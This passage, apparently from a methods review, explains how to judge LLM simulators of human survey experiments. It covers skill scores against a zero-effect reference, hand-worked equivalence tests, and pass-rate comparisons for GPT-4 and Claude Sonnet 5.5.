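Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed the released data with a baseline that does penalize it. Their zero reference is an imaginary simulator that always predicts no effect. It ignores the treatment and has no random noise. One way to use it is to compare squared errors:

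skill = 1 − (simulator's average squared error / zero reference's average squared error)

Skill is 1 for a perfect simulator and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting zero. On 156 contrasts (comparisons of two conditions on one outcome) that the original researchers had hypothesized, GPT-4's correlation was 0.81 but its skill was only 0.10. These contrasts are unrelated to Cui and colleagues' 156 experiments. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions for each experiment by a factor estimated from the other experiments, skill rose to 0.66.

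These numbers are consistent with each other. If r is the correlation and the predictions are k times too large, skill is roughly r²(2k − k²). With r = 0.81 and k = 1, this gives 0.66. A skill of 0.10 implies a k of about 1.9, close to Bickley's factor of two. At k = 2, skill would be zero, so a simulator that ranked treatments very well would have squared errors as large as one that always predicted no effect.

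The exaggeration in this collection is regular enough to correct, which wasn't true of the effects in HumanStudy-Bench. A researcher choosing the strongest of several survey messages can use GPT-4's ranking as it is, and one who wants an effect size can shrink the predictions first.

### An equivalence test by hand

A researcher may want to show that a simulated effect is close enough to the human one for some purpose. A significance test can't do this, because two noisy estimates may fail to differ significantly even when they are far apart. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher fixes a margin δ in advance, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and the simulator passes only if the data rule out a larger one. With E as the simulated effect minus the human effect, and SE as the standard error of that difference, the rule is

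|E| + 1.645 × SE < δ

The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 90% interval, which has to fit between −δ and +δ. For the zero reference, E is the human effect with its sign reversed, and the only uncertainty comes from the human study. Anyone can therefore work out whether the zero reference passes before running a model.

One of the human experiments that Shao and colleagues used is by Andre and colleagues. They told some of their American respondents that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming, then measured how willing respondents were to express their views in public. The treatment raised this willingness by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028, so there was essentially no effect. Shao and colleagues had set the margin at 0.10. The zero reference gets

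0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053

and passes easily. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced an effect of 0.028, which differs from the human one by 0.021. The standard error of the difference is also about 0.028, so the total is 0.067 and Sonnet passes as well. A Qwen model passed with an effect of −0.017, in the wrong direction. Passing this contrast shows that a simulated effect is small, which is correct, but it can't show that the simulated participants react to anything.

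A simulator's pass is evidence that it responds to the treatment only if the zero reference fails the same test, and even then it can pass by luck. Shao and colleagues give an example with a margin of 0.20, a human effect of 0.118 and a standard error of 0.05. The zero reference scores 0.118 + 0.082, just over 0.20, and fails. A simulator with a combined standard error of 0.051 passes if its effect is within 0.116 of the human one, or between about 0.002 and 0.234. Simulated participants who ignored the treatment would show an effect above 0.002 by chance 43% of the time.

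The size of the human sample also limits what any simulator can achieve, because adding simulated participants reduces only their own share of the error. For a pass at margin δ to be possible, a human experiment with two equal groups needs more than 2(1.645/δ)² people in each group, or about 136 for a margin of 0.20 and 540 for a margin of 0.10. At a margin of 0.10, 63% of the 156 contrasts were too imprecise for even a perfect simulator to pass, so a low pass rate would largely reflect the imprecision of the human studies.

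### What GPT-4's 58 passes were worth

All 156 contrasts were precise enough to test at a margin of 0.20. At that margin, GPT-4 passed 58 of them and the zero reference passed 72.

| | Zero reference passes | Zero reference fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 | 98 |
| Total | 72 | 84 | 156 |

A simulator that always predicts zero would also have passed in 42 of the 58 cases where GPT-4 passed (72%). Some overlap is unavoidable because many human effects are small. A simulator that reproduced every human estimate, with noise like GPT-4's, would have shared about half of its passes with the zero prediction.

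The evidence that GPT-4 responds to treatments is its 16 passes on contrasts where the zero reference fails. Shao and colleagues calculated that a simulator with GPT-4's noise but no response to treatments would be expected to pass only 1.58 of these. The difference of 14.4 has a 95% interval from 5.9 to 24.0, so chance does not explain it well. The same unresponsive simulator would be expected to pass 61.4 contrasts in total, slightly more than GPT-4 did, so a benchmark that published only pass totals would have hidden GPT-4's ability to respond to treatments.

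GPT-4 failed the other 68 contrasts in that column, but not all of them were complete misses. An effect of 0.3 that GPT-4 predicted as 0.6 would fail, as would one predicted as 0. Rescaling the predictions raised the number of passes from 16 to 22, so the uniform exaggeration accounts for only a few of the failures. Shao and colleagues plot all 156 contrasts, which is far more informative than a total, but the plot combines the size of each error with its uncertainty. An exaggerated effect and a missing one can end up in the same place, so the plot can't show whether agreement is polarized. The underlying data are public, and the ratio of predicted to human effects would be easy to compute for the contrasts with clear human effects.

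The zero reference looks even better when scored by agreement on significance. People showed no significant effect on 93 of the 156 contrasts, so always predicting no effect matches the human result on 60% of them. GPT-4 matched it on 91 contrasts when Shao and colleagues calculated its standard errors by pairing the predictions across conditions, and on 110 when they treated the predictions as independent. Treating them as independent usually gives larger standard errors, so fewer predictions are significant. The gain of 19 matches suggests that many of GPT-4's disagreements with people were false positives, as they were in Cui and colleagues' reruns.

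The reanalysis was exploratory, and Shao and colleagues chose the margin of 0.20 for this archive after the fact. But the excess overlap with the zero reference held for margins from 0.15 to 0.30. Letting the margin vary between contrasts would still be a mistake. Researchers who looked for any margin at which the simulator passes and the zero reference fails would expect to find one for 48.9 contrasts even with an unresponsive simulator, compared with 63 for GPT-4.

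### Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a response one fifth the human size

GPT-4 is an old model, so Shao and colleagues' preregistered audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a better guide to recent ones. They rebuilt two experiments on climate opinion. Andre and colleagues had studied 4,003 Americans. Geiger and colleagues had told people in 11 countries how widely their compatriots agree about climate change and measured their intention to discuss it. Each simulated participant received a real respondent's answers from before the treatment, then answered the remaining questions once with the message and once without it, in separate sessions.

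The table shows effects in standard deviations. A gradient is how much the effect changes for each additional standard deviation by which people had misjudged public opinion.

| Outcome | People | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet within 0.10? | Zero reference within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to speak up, United States | 0.007 | 0.028 | Yes | Yes |
| Its gradient | −0.016 | −0.002 | Yes | Yes |
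| Intention to discuss, 11 countries | 0.031 | 0.040 | Yes | Yes |
| Its gradient | 0.036 | −0.032 | No | Yes |
| Beliefs about what others think and do, United States | 0.351 | 0.065 | No | No |

Sonnet passed on three of the four intention outcomes, and the zero reference passed on all four. These outcomes were poor tests of whether the model responds, because the messages barely changed people's intentions.

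Sonnet's simulated participants changed their beliefs in much the same pattern as people did, but by far too little. The message changed what Americans believed about one another, raising their beliefs about the norm by 0.351 standard deviations. It raised the simulated participants' beliefs by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Participants who had underestimated public support by more also updated by more, and this gradient was nearly as steep in the simulation (−0.162) as in people (−0.182). A simulator that never responds would have a gradient of zero.

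HumanStudy-Bench would probably score this partial response as close to a complete miss. Suppose a benchmark simulated 3,987 people in two separate groups, matching the number who answered the belief questions, and their answers varied as much as the human ones. The approximate Bayes factor formula would give an effect of 0.065 a PAS of about 0.12. Doubling the effect to 0.13 would raise the PAS to 0.99, although the effect would still be little more than a third of the human one. A reader would not suspect a weak response from either score.

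The audit also found no sign of the exaggeration that was common in the two large collections. Its 95% intervals excluded an overestimate of more than 0.08 on either average intention effect, and all five models that answered the belief questions fell short of the human change, with effects from −0.075 to 0.197. Each simulated participant had the respondent's earlier answers in the prompt, which may have prevented exaggeration by keeping the later answers close to them. Sonnet identified the American experiment in 20 out of 20 attempts, but recognizing it didn't produce an effect of the right size.

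Shao and colleagues had registered the belief outcome as descriptive, and they decided to emphasize it and added the zero reference only after seeing the results. The gap between 0.351 and 0.065 is too large for sampling error to explain, but it concerns one outcome in one experiment, and a different outcome would have given a different impression of the model.

A second audit, of group discussions, found weak responses for a more mundane reason, a ceiling on the number of facts groups could mention. In the human experiment, groups of five had to pool 30 facts, and an AI facilitator raised the number they mentioned by 2.9. In Sonnet's simulation, it raised the number by 1.02. But Sonnet's groups already mentioned 27.24 facts without a facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.76, less than the human groups did. With the facilitator, Qwen's groups mentioned 1.39 more facts and Mistral's mentioned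 1.79 fewer.

### How the mix of effects shapes the total

The share of tests on which a simulator and people reach the same significance verdict depends on π, the share of tests where people show an effect:

agreement = π × (share of human effects reproduced) + (1 − π) × (share of human null results reproduced)

The table applies this to four simple simulators. The eager one reproduces 77% of human effects and finds a significant effect in 75% of the null cases, both roughly in the middle of Cui and colleagues' ranges. The cautious one is invented, with rates of 40% and 10%.

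| Simulator | 95% of tests show a human effect | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 74% | 56% | 46% |
| Cautious | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Always finds the human effect, and one in every null case | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Zero reference | 5% | 40% | 60% |

The right-hand column resembles the 156 survey contrasts, 63 of which showed a significant effect in people. The left-hand column resembles HumanStudy-Bench, whose designers chose well-supported effects. The eager simulator beats the cautious one by 31 points in the left-hand column and loses by 24 in the right-hand one, although neither changes its behavior. A researcher who tests many unproven ideas should care more about the right-hand column, but the zero reference also gets a respectable score there despite being useless.

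Actual pass rates follow the same pattern. GPT-4 passed the equivalence test on 37% of the hypothesized contrasts but on only 13% of all 1,678 possible comparisons between conditions in the archive. The zero reference's pass rate also fell, from 46% to 18%. Shao and colleagues recommend reporting the zero reference's threshold beside every equivalence result. Calculating it requires only the human estimate and its standard error.

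Correlations depend on the mix of experiments for a different reason: the largest effects dominate them. Suppose people show no effect in five experiments, an effect of 0.15 in three and an effect of 0.60 in two. A simulator reproduces the two large effects exactly and predicts zero for everything else. It misses three of the five real effects, yet its correlation with the human results is 0.96. A correlation can therefore be high when agreement is all-or-nothing, or when the simulator predicts every effect to be about twice its real size.

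The correlation also depends on how widely the human effects vary. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to the human effects. Its correlation with those effects will be about 0.83 if their standard deviation is 0.3, and about 0.45 if it is 0.1. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did worse on the megastudies, since treatments that compete to change the same outcome often have similar effects. It could also contribute to the gap between the correlation of 0.85 for the survey experiments and the roughly 0.5 that Hullman and colleagues give for Cui and colleagues' collection, although the two projects also used different models, materials and ways of measuring effects.
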